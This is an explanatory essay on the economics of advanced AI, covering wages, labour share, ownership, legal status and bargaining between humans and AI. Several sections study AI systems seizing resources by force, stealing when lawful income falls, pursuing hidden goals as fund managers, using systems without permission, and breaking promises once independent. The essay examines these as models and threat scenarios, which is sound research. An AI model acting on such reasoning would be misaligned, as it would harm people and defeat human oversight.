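Restrepo gives rough figures for how far off this might be. All the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would perform about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. World computing power grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace it would take another 26 to 37 years to match all human brains combined. This could overstate the time, since an AI may be able to do an accountant's work without matching everything her brain does.

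Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, even though labour's share of income disappears. Suppose some workers moved to a region without AI and produced what they used to. They would earn their old wages there, so they must earn at least that much in a competitive economy with AI. The proof requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land, people in the region without AI would have to outbid everyone else for it and might no longer earn their old wages. Restrepo replies that wages and land income together would still rise, which helps people who own land but not those who only work.

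Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power. That economy corresponds to the top row of the table for K = 10, where the wage is 1, the same as in the bottom row. Restrepo's result therefore rules out a wage below 1, but someone earning 4.7 when machines can do 70% of tasks could still lose almost four fifths of her pay.

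Wages fall much further in Hanson's model than in Restrepo's. In Hanson's, the human wage halves every two years. Computers multiply faster than the other inputs they need, so each computer adds less to output. In Restrepo's model, computing power is the only scarce input, so doubling it eventually doubles output. Each unit of computing power therefore keeps its value, and so does the human work it could replace.

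How abruptly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a job can disappear as soon as someone finds out how to automate it. Until AI can do the last task left to a group of workers, they may earn unusually high pay, because only they can do something that everyone needs. Once it can, their wages drop at once to the cost of the computing power that does the same work.

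### Goods that need a human maker

An AI that can reproduce a pianist's sound might still not replace the pianist if the audience comes to hear a person. Korinek and Suh consider a related case in which society reserves some jobs, such as priest and judge, for humans. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could have a large effect on the labour share. Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human-made goods, L, according to

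u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

However much people buy, machine-made goods can give them up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But there are only so many people, so L stays the same while K grows. If L is 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to a buyer, human workers receive these shares of spending:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
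| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the time K is 10, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. Their price falls faster than their quantity rises, so total spending on them shrinks. This happens whenever doubling the quantity of machine-made goods more than halves the value of an additional one. People then spend nearly all their income on concerts, sport and other things they want from each other.

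Trammell thinks standard models make a high labour share look less likely than it is. They usually assume that making a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. Under that assumption, the labour share stays high only if people remain essential for making machines as well as the things they consume. But nobody cares whether a human welded the frame of a factory robot. If machines become cheap while concerts by human performers don't, human work can keep a large share of spending without being needed in any factory.

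Even so, he expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. Human work won't be the only scarce thing. People would also bid for many other goods that may stay in limited supply, such as seafront land. Some machine-made goods may stay valuable however plentiful they become. For example, each increase in computing power might add more years of healthy life. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Someone who goes to a concert by human musicians gives up the evening as well as the price of the ticket, and a machine might provide a far better way to spend that evening.

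These reasons cast doubt on the banjo-playing economy but don't prove that it can't happen, and much depends on tastes that nobody has yet observed. A positive labour share might also do little for most workers. Trammell says it could settle below 5%, or stay higher only because a few star entertainers earn enormous sums. He focuses on shares and leaves open what happens to wages. The most straightforward models predict that wages rise, but he thinks they could also fall to zero.

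### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues have estimated how far the labour share could fall by 2030, in a paper for the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI systems. The paper gives three scenarios but no probabilities for them. In these scenarios, AI directly affects only cognitive work, which covers the management, professional, sales and office jobs that employ 62% of American workers. The changes in GDP, incomes and wages below are relative to an economy without AI.

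| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
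| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI works alone on three quarters of the 12% of tasks it touches, or 9% of tasks. New tasks for people offset a quarter of that loss, so labour loses 6.75% of its tasks. The automated tasks become cheap while customers still need the human ones, so a larger share of spending goes to human work, which adds back about 2%. Capital becomes scarcer and earns more, which takes away 1.5%. Together, these changes lower the labour share by about 6.2%, from 60% to roughly 56.4%, compared with 56.1% in the exact solution.

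In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter and GDP rises by a third. Workers' total income is therefore about the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital get nearly all of the gain. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as support for his view that a lower labour share need not mean lower labour income.

Within this total, the wage bill for cognitive jobs falls by 31% and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, while other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Tabarrok thinks this adjustment is easier than it looks, because accountants don't have to retrain as nurses if they retire and young people choose nursing over accounting. When he extends the scenarios to ten years, workers as a group need compensation only in the modest one. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they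 leave out advances in robotics. Nurses and electricians gain so much in the extreme scenario because it assumes that no machine can do their work, an assumption that becomes harder to defend the further the forecast extends.

Capital accumulation matters as much here as it does in Korinek and Suh's model. The main scenarios assume that a 1% rise in what capital earns before depreciation increases the capital stock by 3%. If the capital stock increases by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2% lower than without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the average wage ends up 30.1% higher. The labour share varies much less across these cases, between 41% and 49%, so it is a poor guide to whether wages rise or fall.

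Total labour income can also fall. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with scarce capital, very slow re-employment, no new tasks and nearly full automation of whatever AI affects. GDP then rises by 7.2%, but workers as a group lose income worth 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Each of these assumptions is within the range the paper considers elsewhere.

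Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises the model for measuring what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Korinek's frontier shows that an economy can in principle run without human customers, but this describes a long-run equilibrium. While millions of office workers are losing their pay, shops may lose customers before other buyers replace them. The model's paper acknowledges that it leaves this out, and the omission makes its unemployment figures look optimistic.

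The growth figures may instead be too low, because the model leaves out some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, describes the extreme one as probably driven by AI systems that improve themselves. But in the model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. The extreme scenario's rapid AI progress is therefore an assumption, and the model can't be used to judge how likely it is.

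In August 2026, the same economists surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. They converted the answers into settings for the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with a labour share of 57.2% and GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

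### What the job figures can show so far

According to Korinek and colleagues, AI's effects on the American labour market as a whole were still muted in 2026. They describe the evidence on starting wages in the jobs most exposed to AI as mixed. The muted effects could mean that AI is a modest technology, or that the economy is at the beginning of a much larger change.

Their measures of AI use suggest why it is hard to tell. One compares the tasks in each occupation with what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work, counting a task fully if Claude does it and as half if Claude only assists. By this measure, AI reaches 22% of the work in cognitive jobs, 1% in other jobs and 14% overall. According to a census survey, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, and because large firms use it more, these employed 32% of workers. But most of these firms use it for few tasks and only some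 of the time, so the economists assume that people use AI in about one in ten cases where it could help.

Multiplying 14% by one tenth gives 1.4% of all human work. Between half and three quarters of Claude's use looks like automation, in which the user hands over the whole job, so at most about 1% of human work would have moved to AI by mid-2026. In an average month of the 2010s, about 0.8% of Americans employed in cognitive jobs and 1.8% of those in other jobs became unemployed, or roughly 1.2% of all workers. Even if all the work that AI had taken over in several years had led to job losses, those losses would be about as large as the number of people who become unemployed in one ordinary month, and they could easily go unnoticed in national employment figures.

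The estimate is rough and probably low, because the Claude data are from late 2025 and leave out rarely used tasks. Economy-wide averages can also hide losses in particular occupations or among first-time job seekers. But the estimate shows that stable employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence against the extreme scenario. All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

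Earlier job losses suggest what displaced workers would face. In the 2010s, about 22% of unemployed Americans found a job each month. Only 19% of those who came from cognitive work found one outside it, and people who changed occupation after losing their jobs tended to take the largest pay cuts. If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would be looking for jobs that other employers had not yet created. The median respondent in the survey expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search.

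### From labour's share to the human share

People also receive income from shares, houses, land and patents. Humanity's share of all income is therefore

human share = labour share + (fraction of other income owned by humans) × (1 − labour share)

As long as AI systems own nothing, humans receive all non-labour income, so the human share of total income is 100% whatever the labour share is. The next table shows what happens if humans receive less of the non-labour income.

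| Labour share | Humans own all other income | Humans own 90% | Humans own half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| 45.2% | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| 5% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

In the first column of results, a collapse in the labour share moves income from people who work to people who own capital and land, not from humans to machines. This can still be disastrous for someone who owns nothing. In the other columns, a higher labour share protects humanity against the loss of other income. If half of that other income is lost, humanity loses a fifth of its total income when the labour share is 60%, but almost half when it is 5%. Automation therefore makes the ownership of capital and land more important, even if it doesn't change who owns them.

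Income also differs from absorption. In Korinek's model, at the human maximum and with machines four times as productive as people, humans who own the land and the machines receive all the income but spend a third of it maintaining the machines.

Neither share measures control, since an AI system may decide how a pension fund invests its members' money. Trammell's example shows that we can't infer who has control even when labour's share is very high. When K is 10, people earn 99% of all income by performing for each other, and machines receive 1%. But machine-made goods provide about 94% of everyone's satisfaction, so whoever could switch the machines off would have far more power than we would guess from the income figures.

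## Starting wealth, ownership and legal rights

A worker who loses her job to software keeps whatever else she owns. That property matters less while most income comes from wages, because nearly everyone starts adult life with labour to sell. If wages shrink to a small part of all income, people have to live on the claims to income they already hold.

Suppose a fifth of the population owns 80% of all capital and land and earns 40% of all wages. When labour's share of income is 60%, everyone else receives

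60% × 0.6 + 40% × 0.2 = 44%

of total income. When labour's share falls to 5%, they receive 22%, and at zero they receive 20%, which is simply their share of ownership. Nobody has taken any property from them. If output has grown tenfold by the time they receive 22%, they are five times as rich as before. But anyone among them who owned nothing has lost most of her income, and at a labour share of zero she has none.

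AI systems start with no wealth of their own, because their earnings belong to their owners. They could still direct resources if owners put them in charge of assets, companies acted on their decisions, or the law let them own property.

### Managing other people's money

Korinek describes AI as moving through stages, from calculator to adviser to delegated agent to autonomous actor. With each stage, the owner can check less of what the AI does. She can reject an adviser's proposal before any money moves, but with a delegated agent she mostly sees results. Korinek says economists have thought a lot about the first two stages and have barely begun on the others.

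*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent instructed to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The owner can't specify every choice this involves, just as a contract can't cover every event. The agent fills the gaps according to goals that emerged from its training, and even its developers can't be sure what those goals are.

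A small gap between the agent's goals and the owner's can be expensive and very hard to detect. Suppose an AI manager puts slightly more of a pension fund into chip makers than is good for the members, and this lowers the fund's annual return by half a percentage point. If the fund would otherwise earn 5% a year, it ends up 17% smaller after 40 years. Suppose also that its returns typically differ from those of similar funds by 5 percentage points a year for unrelated reasons. A statistician would then need about 400 years of results to detect the shortfall with reasonable confidence.

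A regulator with data on 400 such funds could in principle detect it in one year. But this works only if the funds' other differences average out, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If every fund used the same model, there would also be no unbiased fund for comparison.

The same problem arises when AI agents shop for people. Market prices stay roughly right if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and unbiased. But if millions of agents favour the same marketplace, they shift demand across the economy without owning anything. That bias may also benefit a human company that has learnt to manipulate the agents, so AIs do not always gain the control that owners lose.

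Owners may have good reasons to let an AI make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct earlier errors or add new ones. The person or system with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. A human who corrects 60% of errors and turns 5% of correct decisions into errors has a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 80% and adds errors to 2% has a ratio of 40, so it should review the human's work. Hadfield and Koh expect the final decision-maker to be human for now, but don't consider this inevitable.

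### Companies run by AI systems

American law doesn't allow an AI system to own property, sign a contract or sue in its own name. A corporation can do all three, but people have to direct it. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Those directors can still follow a program's advice on every decision, which weakens the rule.

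The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a program could control a limited liability company that has no members. Someone would set up the company, write rules that bind it to follow the program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Whether this would work is contested. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the law might one day treat advanced robots as "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, but its resolution did not create such a status.

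*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and be sued like any other company, but AI systems would run it. Its human owners would have to register publicly, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was recorded. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. A payment above the limit would fail, as it would on a credit card.

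The proposal aims to give AI systems something to lose. The A-corp would own the money that pays for their computing power, so a court fine against it would leave them less able to pursue their goals. A copy that escaped with no assets would struggle to buy computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they could sue. A-corps would eventually become compulsory for AI agents that act in public, partly because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, can't choose whom they deal with.

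This would let courts identify who is responsible, but it would also make it normal for humans to own companies they do not run. Owners would depend heavily on their power to replace the manager or demand a payout. Suppose two A-corps start at the same size and each earn 20% a year on their assets. One pays half its profits to its owner and the other reinvests everything. After 20 years, the second is almost six times as large as the first. On paper, its owner is much richer than the first's owner, but she has received nothing, and her wealth depends on whether she can make the company pay her.

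*How to Count AIs* expects competition to eliminate A-corps that waste their resources, leaving those that have coherent goals and respond to legal penalties. Competition could also favour companies that never pay their owners. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime.

Hadfield and Koh compare two ways of making AI agents accountable. The law could require a registered human or company to answer for everything an agent does, but courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The law could instead make the agent a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize. The A-corp combines parts of both, because the company holds the assets and humans own the company. Under full legal personhood, an AI could hold property that no human ultimately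 owns.

### Would property rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for AI property rights. They imagine an AI with its own goals and humans who could switch it off. Each side has reason to attack first, even though both would do better in peace. If AI systems can own property and enforce contracts, each side profits from continuing to deal with the other and has more to lose by attacking. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett similarly argues that an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to deceive people or rebel.

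This argument holds when an AI earns enough from lawful work, but its main weakness is that this income may fall. Suppose an AI earns $100,000 a year lawfully. At a discount rate of 5%, this income is worth $2 million to it. An attempt to steal $1 million with an even chance of success is worth only $500,000, and the AI would lose its income whether or not it succeeded, so it keeps working. But if its lawful income falls to $20,000 a year, that income is worth only $400,000, and the AI does better by attempting the theft.

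Critics reply that property rights protect humans only as long as AI systems gain from trade or somebody can enforce the law. Mohseni's condition for a mutually beneficial division is consistent with this, because it fails once AI can do well enough without human cooperation. Competition could also reduce what AI systems earn. Korinek's model predicts that if owners can copy machines cheaply, each machine will earn only its upkeep. An AI would then have no savings for property rights to protect, though it would still lose the income that keeps it running if those rights collapsed.

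AI systems would also have to believe that their rights will last. A government that grants property rights can withdraw them, and a bank account is of little use to an AI whose developer plans to replace it next year.

One exception to Korinek's Iron Law is an economy where AIs have no property rights, which is a reason to refuse them those rights. But the type of property matters. In his one-good economy, the human population stays at its maximum even if machines keep everything they earn, and falls only when machines also receive income from land.

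One compromise would let AI systems keep what they earn but not own land. This would be hard to enforce, because an AI with savings could buy shares in a company that owns land. The ban would have to cover indirect ownership too, but a broader ban would leave an AI with fewer uses for its money and so less reason to keep the peace.

### When buying from a stronger AI drains the buyer

The peace argument assumes that trade benefits both sides. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy where humans may do better by refusing to trade. In this economy, a fixed amount of money circulates, and each party spends a constant fraction of its money on its own side's products and the rest on the other side's. Each party cares only about its long-run satisfaction.

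In this economy, two parties trade only if each gets at least twice as much satisfaction from a dollar spent on the other's products as from a dollar spent on its own. If the other side spends all its money on your products and you buy only your own, you end up with all the money. If you instead buy everything from the other side, you hold half the money on average, so each dollar has to give you twice as much satisfaction to make up for it.

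Suppose AI systems serve every customer, including other AI systems, better than humans do. AI systems then never buy from humans, so a dollar that a human spends on AI never returns to humans, and a human who keeps buying from AI eventually runs out of money. Cai and colleagues find that in the long run humans trade only with humans and AI systems only with AI systems, so superintelligence is "useless" in the sense that people get nothing from it.

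A buyer may even avoid the supplier that offers more satisfaction per dollar if another supplier spends more of its money with the buyer. In another example, one supplier offers 9.8 units of satisfaction per dollar but spends only 1% of its money with the buyer, while the other offers 1 unit and spends half. If the buyer uses only the first supplier, it ends up with less than 3% of all money, compared with 27% if it uses only the second. The buyer's long-run satisfaction is very slightly higher with the second, at about 0.274 against 0.271.

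Ignoring everything but the long run is a strong assumption, since someone who needs an operation this year may sensibly pay for it even if it leaves her poorer. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, let people discount the future. In their example, two humans and an AI pass around a single unit of wealth. The first human can get 100 units of satisfaction by buying from the AI once, after which the money never returns. Or she can get 5 units by buying from the second human, who then buys from her, so that she has the money again every other period. Her two options are worth the same when

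5/(1 − γ²) = 100

where γ is the weight she puts on the next period compared with this one. She avoids the AI only if γ is above about 0.975. If a period is a year, her discount rate must be below about 2.6%.

If she is less patient, she buys from the AI as soon as she has the money, and the second human loses all future sales to her, no matter how patient he is. A community that wanted to keep its money would therefore need nearly everyone to cooperate.

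The result depends even more on the assumption in Cai and colleagues' model that each party's prices never change. When money drains out of a community, its members have less to spend and their prices tend to fall, which makes their products more attractive to outsiders. David Hume described this for trade between countries in 1752.

If prices can adjust, the doubling rule gives a different condition. Each side has a ratio: the satisfaction it gets from a dollar spent on the other side's products, divided by the satisfaction it gets from a dollar spent on its own side's products. Some price level makes trade worthwhile for both sides if the two ratios multiply to at least 4.

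Suppose the human ratio is 50 and the AI ratio is 0.1, which gives a product of 5. At the original prices, the AI buys nothing from people. If human prices fall by 95%, each dollar buys 20 times as much from people as before. The AI ratio rises to 2 and the human ratio falls to 2.5, so both sides can trade. The claim that humans must avoid any AI that is better at everything therefore depends on prices being fixed. But if the AI ratio starts at 0.01, the product is 0.5 and no price level lets both sides trade. The AI ratio would be this low if AI systems had almost no use for anything people make or do.

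Two further assumptions make running out of money look worse than it has to be. The first is that the total amount of money never changes, but governments can create more and give it to people. The second, in Yang and colleagues' example, is that a person without money cannot even work for herself, whereas real people without dollars can still barter, or farm if they have land.

In the models, paying for AI services by selling assets is a real danger. Someone who owns a field can pay an AI doctor every year out of the rent, but if she sells the field to pay the doctor, she has no rent left for later visits. Refusing to trade doesn't protect people who own no land, though, because AI companies can still outbid them for it.

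### Owners and everyone else

Today, people pay companies for AI services, and the companies pass the money on to employees, suppliers and shareholders. In Cai and colleagues' model, a single "agent" can stand for all the AI systems that one technology company owns. Under this interpretation, money drains from people who don't own AI to people who do, and the drain stops if the owners spend enough on what the non-owners sell.

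Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* is about this contest between humans. They expect full automation to let wealth become far more concentrated, because falling returns would no longer limit how much the rich can accumulate. Losing wages would also take away a way for people who start with nothing to catch up. Someone who saves $5,000 a year from her wages at a 5% return has about $604,000 after 40 years. Someone who starts with $100,000 and only reinvests the returns at the same rate has about $704,000. Without wages, the first person would end with nothing, while the second would still have $704,000.

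If everyone earns the same return and reinvests the same fraction of it, relative wealth never changes, so whoever owns the most when wages disappear will always own the most. AI may widen the gap if some people have better agents. Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments in which some AI agents could get much better deals than others. They also describe a model in which, as coordination costs fall, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms that operate across industries. This puts decisions in fewer hands, though it need not concentrate wealth if ordinary people own shares in those firms.

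Critics of Trammell and Patel dispute the premises more than the arithmetic. Albrecht, for instance, expects demand for human services to last, and in his example 4.5% of spending goes to labour. That share would matter most to people who own nothing, but it would barely change the distribution in the example at the start of this section. The less wealthy four fifths would still receive only about 22% of income.

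Mowshowitz doubts the argument's implicit assumptions. The argument requires human owners to keep control of their property after AI does all the work. If an owner's claim depends on courts, police and managers that are themselves AI systems, legal title may offer little protection. Even if these systems do what owners want, everyone else may lose. Korinek distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it serves society's goals. An AI that helps one family buy up a region's farmland could be perfectly aligned in the direct sense.

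### Saving up for a share of AI

If starting wealth decides who benefits from AI, people have a reason to get rich before it arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models this race. One day, AI takes over all human work, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to

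(its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more wealth than another gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values favour the rich more strongly.

The next table gives Maresca's one-year interest rates at the start of the race under two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive. One set is from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other, from the forecasting website Metaculus, puts more probability on the next few years. To show what λ means, the second column shows the formula's result for a society where half the households are three times as rich as the other half.

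| λ | AI labour going to the richer half | Interest rate, Cotra's forecast | Interest rate, Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 75% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 90% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 99% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because only capital, and not loans to other people, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. At 3%, everyone would want to borrow to buy capital and nobody would want to lend, so the rate rises until borrowing is no longer attractive. Meanwhile, the extra saving makes capital plentiful and lowers what it earns in production. The interest rate therefore ends up above the return on capital, although the two are normally close.

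Maresca assumes that all households are identical, so they all give up consumption to compete for AI labour but end up with the same shares as if none of them had saved more. At first they save about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. When λ is 0, they instead consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later.

The predicted jump to between 10% and 16% is therefore best read as what happens when everyone sees a very strong incentive and can respond to it. Most real households probably don't share Cotra's or Metaculus's expectations, as Maresca points out, and many have little to save. If interest rates stay low, people may not expect AI to replace their work, or they may not expect wealth to decide who controls AI, but we couldn't tell which from the rates alone.

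If some households are richer than others, the race could have winners. A family that spends its whole wage on rent and food can't save 80% of it, while a rich family can save heavily and still live well. Maresca also keeps the total amount of AI labour fixed, so households compete for shares of it at a single moment. If firms can keep building AI systems afterwards, a latecomer with some money can still buy one, so falling behind earlier does her less harm.

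How ownership is divided among humans also affects how easily control could pass to AI. If millions of people own shares in AI and make their own decisions about them, an AI would need the trust of very many owners before it directed most of the economy, but it would need the trust of only a few hundred if they owned nearly everything. Owners that rich could afford to monitor their AI managers closely, but they might well leave that to AI too.

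## Bargaining power and force

A landowner can live on her rent only as long as nobody takes the land. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how a human economy and an AI economy on the same planet might conflict over energy, land and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights and take all physical capital, leaving people with whatever income it chose, possibly none. The paper sets this case aside to discuss taxes and benefits, but Korinek's list of forces includes it as "brute force".

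### An economy without property rights

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses the "jungle" economy of Piccione and Rubinstein, in which people take goods by force instead of trading for them. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything in the process. In this model, an AI even slightly stronger than the strongest human ends up with all resources, provided that the last unit is still of some use to it.

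The usual example is Nick Bostrom's AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. With today's methods, it would need metal and machinery but have no use for a wheat field. If it learned to make paperclips from other materials, it would have a reason to take those too.

In a second version of the model, the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources on each increase. Suppose people at every level of strength hold equal amounts, so that an AI stronger than a fraction y of humanity can take a fraction y of all resources. If reaching that strength uses 0.4 × y² of all resources, every increase brings in more than it uses. The AI takes everything, spends 40% of it on strength and has 60% left for paperclips. If reaching that strength uses y² instead, the AI takes only half of all resources, spends half of what it takes on strength and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. In either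 case, it needs a first gain that requires no spending, perhaps by persuading the weakest people to hand something over.

In 2026, AI developers reported cases of AI agents using computer systems without permission. These cases are evidence about safeguards rather than wealth, because using a server without permission doesn't give an agent a lasting claim to it.

Gans's jungle model overstates how decisive force is because it assumes that the strong lose nothing by fighting and that the weak can't join together. An AI stronger than any single person could still be weaker than an army, or could lose much of its equipment defeating one.

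### Why an AI might hold back

Gans argues that an AI might not seize resources even if doing so would serve its goal. He assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then have to switch on a specialist in gaining power if it wanted more power itself. The specialist would soon be more powerful than the paperclip AI and would use all resources to gain still more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem that people face with AI. If it were intelligent enough to foresee this, it would leave the specialist switched off. It would still switch on research AIs, because they couldn't take anything from it.

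The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist the goal of collecting resources for paperclips. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be completely certain it had enough power. It would keep gaining more instead of finishing its task and switching itself off.

The argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its goals. Gans leaves open whether this is possible and says researchers should focus on it. The argument also covers only AIs that start with a goal other than power, so it doesn't rule out a government or a criminal gang building the power specialist directly.

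If AIs do hold back, they can get resources only through voluntary trade, but they can still make some people worse off. In Korinek's one-good economy, the machines take nothing by force, yet people without land end up with wages too low to live on. Gans's conclusion that AIs limited to voluntary trade can't make humans worse off is therefore too strong.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Mohseni models a situation between free trade and plunder, in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources and each can help or hurt the other. If they don't agree, each side gets what it can secure without the other's cooperation, and bargaining guarantees neither side more than that. People may therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than before AI, because refusing it would be even worse. This applies even without formal talks, as long as each side's behaviour depends on what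 the other could do.

Besides the AI's independence (how much of its output it could still produce without people), the outcome depends mainly on these quantities:

- The cost that humans can impose is the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed, for example because people cut its power lines.
- The cost of conflict for humans is the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they would lose if bargaining failed.
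- Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff, with the rest of the weight on its own goal.

Mohseni measures how well off humans are by

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s × human share)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, a quarter of the resources gives the same payoff, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

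An AI with an alignment of zero gives people resources only to keep their cooperation or to avoid a conflict. It can leave them better off than before AI only if

share humans need < (1 − independence) + cost humans can impose

When s is 4 and humans can impose no cost, independence must be below 0.75. An AI with an independence of exactly 0.75 gains a quarter of its output from human cooperation, so it won't give up more than a quarter of the resources for it. If people could also destroy a tenth of its output, the limit would rise to 0.85. If the AI were fully independent, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of it. (These figures assume that sustaining human work and institutions takes no more than a quarter of the resources.)

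In this condition, the AI's capability (its output per unit of resources) matters only because it affects how much a threat is worth. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they threaten 30% of the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only 3% if it produces 1,000. Their threats would stop mattering unless the amount they could destroy grew as fast as the AI's output.

Even when the condition holds, people may get a bad deal. Mohseni uses a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash, in which the two sides choose the division that maximises

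(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p

Each side's gain is what it gets from a deal minus what it would get without one. The AI's bargaining power, p, stands for other advantages such as patience and speed. If s is 4, independence is 0.5 and humans cannot hurt the AI, the formula gives humans the following shares.

| If bargaining fails, humans lose | Equal bargaining power (p = 0.5) | Stronger AI (p = 0.85) |
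|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 29% |
| Half of what they had before AI | 26% | 15% |

Humans need a 25% share to be as well off as they were before AI, so three of these deals leave them better off and one does not. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, the human share in the bottom row falls to about 9.5%, which gives humans no more than they would have without a deal, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Being indispensable therefore doesn't guarantee humans a good deal if they would also suffer badly when negotiations fail.

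Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. A mutually beneficial division existed in 62% of them, but an AI with an alignment of zero agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the settings, so they are not probabilities.

### How much an independent AI must care

A fully independent AI that humans can't hurt loses output on every unit of resources it leaves to them, so it will leave them resources only if it gives their payoff enough weight.

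With s at 4 and capability at 10, leaving humans a quarter of the resources costs the AI 2.5 units of output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if

alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 2.5

so its alignment must be at least 0.80. At a capability of 100, the cost rises to 25 units and the minimum to 0.98. These minimums apply whatever the bargaining procedure. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs an alignment of 0.87 and 0.99 instead.

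The figure of 0.98 depends on the units, so it doesn't mean that an AI has to be "98% safe". If we count paperclips in boxes of ten, a capability of 10 becomes 1 and the minimum alignment drops from 0.80 to 0.28, although the AI behaves exactly as before. Whatever the units, when capability rises tenfold, the weight on the human payoff has to rise tenfold relative to the weight on the AI's own goal, here from about 4:1 to about 40:1. In any fixed units, the required alignment therefore approaches 1 as capability grows.

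This assumes the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that the more capable the AI becomes, the more an extra unit of resources is worth to it relative to what that unit is worth to people.

### Promises and hidden abilities

People might accept a more independent AI if it promised to keep treating them well. But the AI may have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needs them. People who expect this may stop its development while they still can, even when both sides would do better by continuing on the present terms.

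More alignment can make this problem worse before it makes it better. In an example, Mohseni considers many possible later situations that differ in the AI's independence and bargaining power. Humans wastefully stop development in 65% of them if the AI's alignment is zero, and in 86% if it is 0.8, because an AI with that much alignment already gives humans all the resources, so they have more to lose. The share falls to 43% at an alignment of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above.

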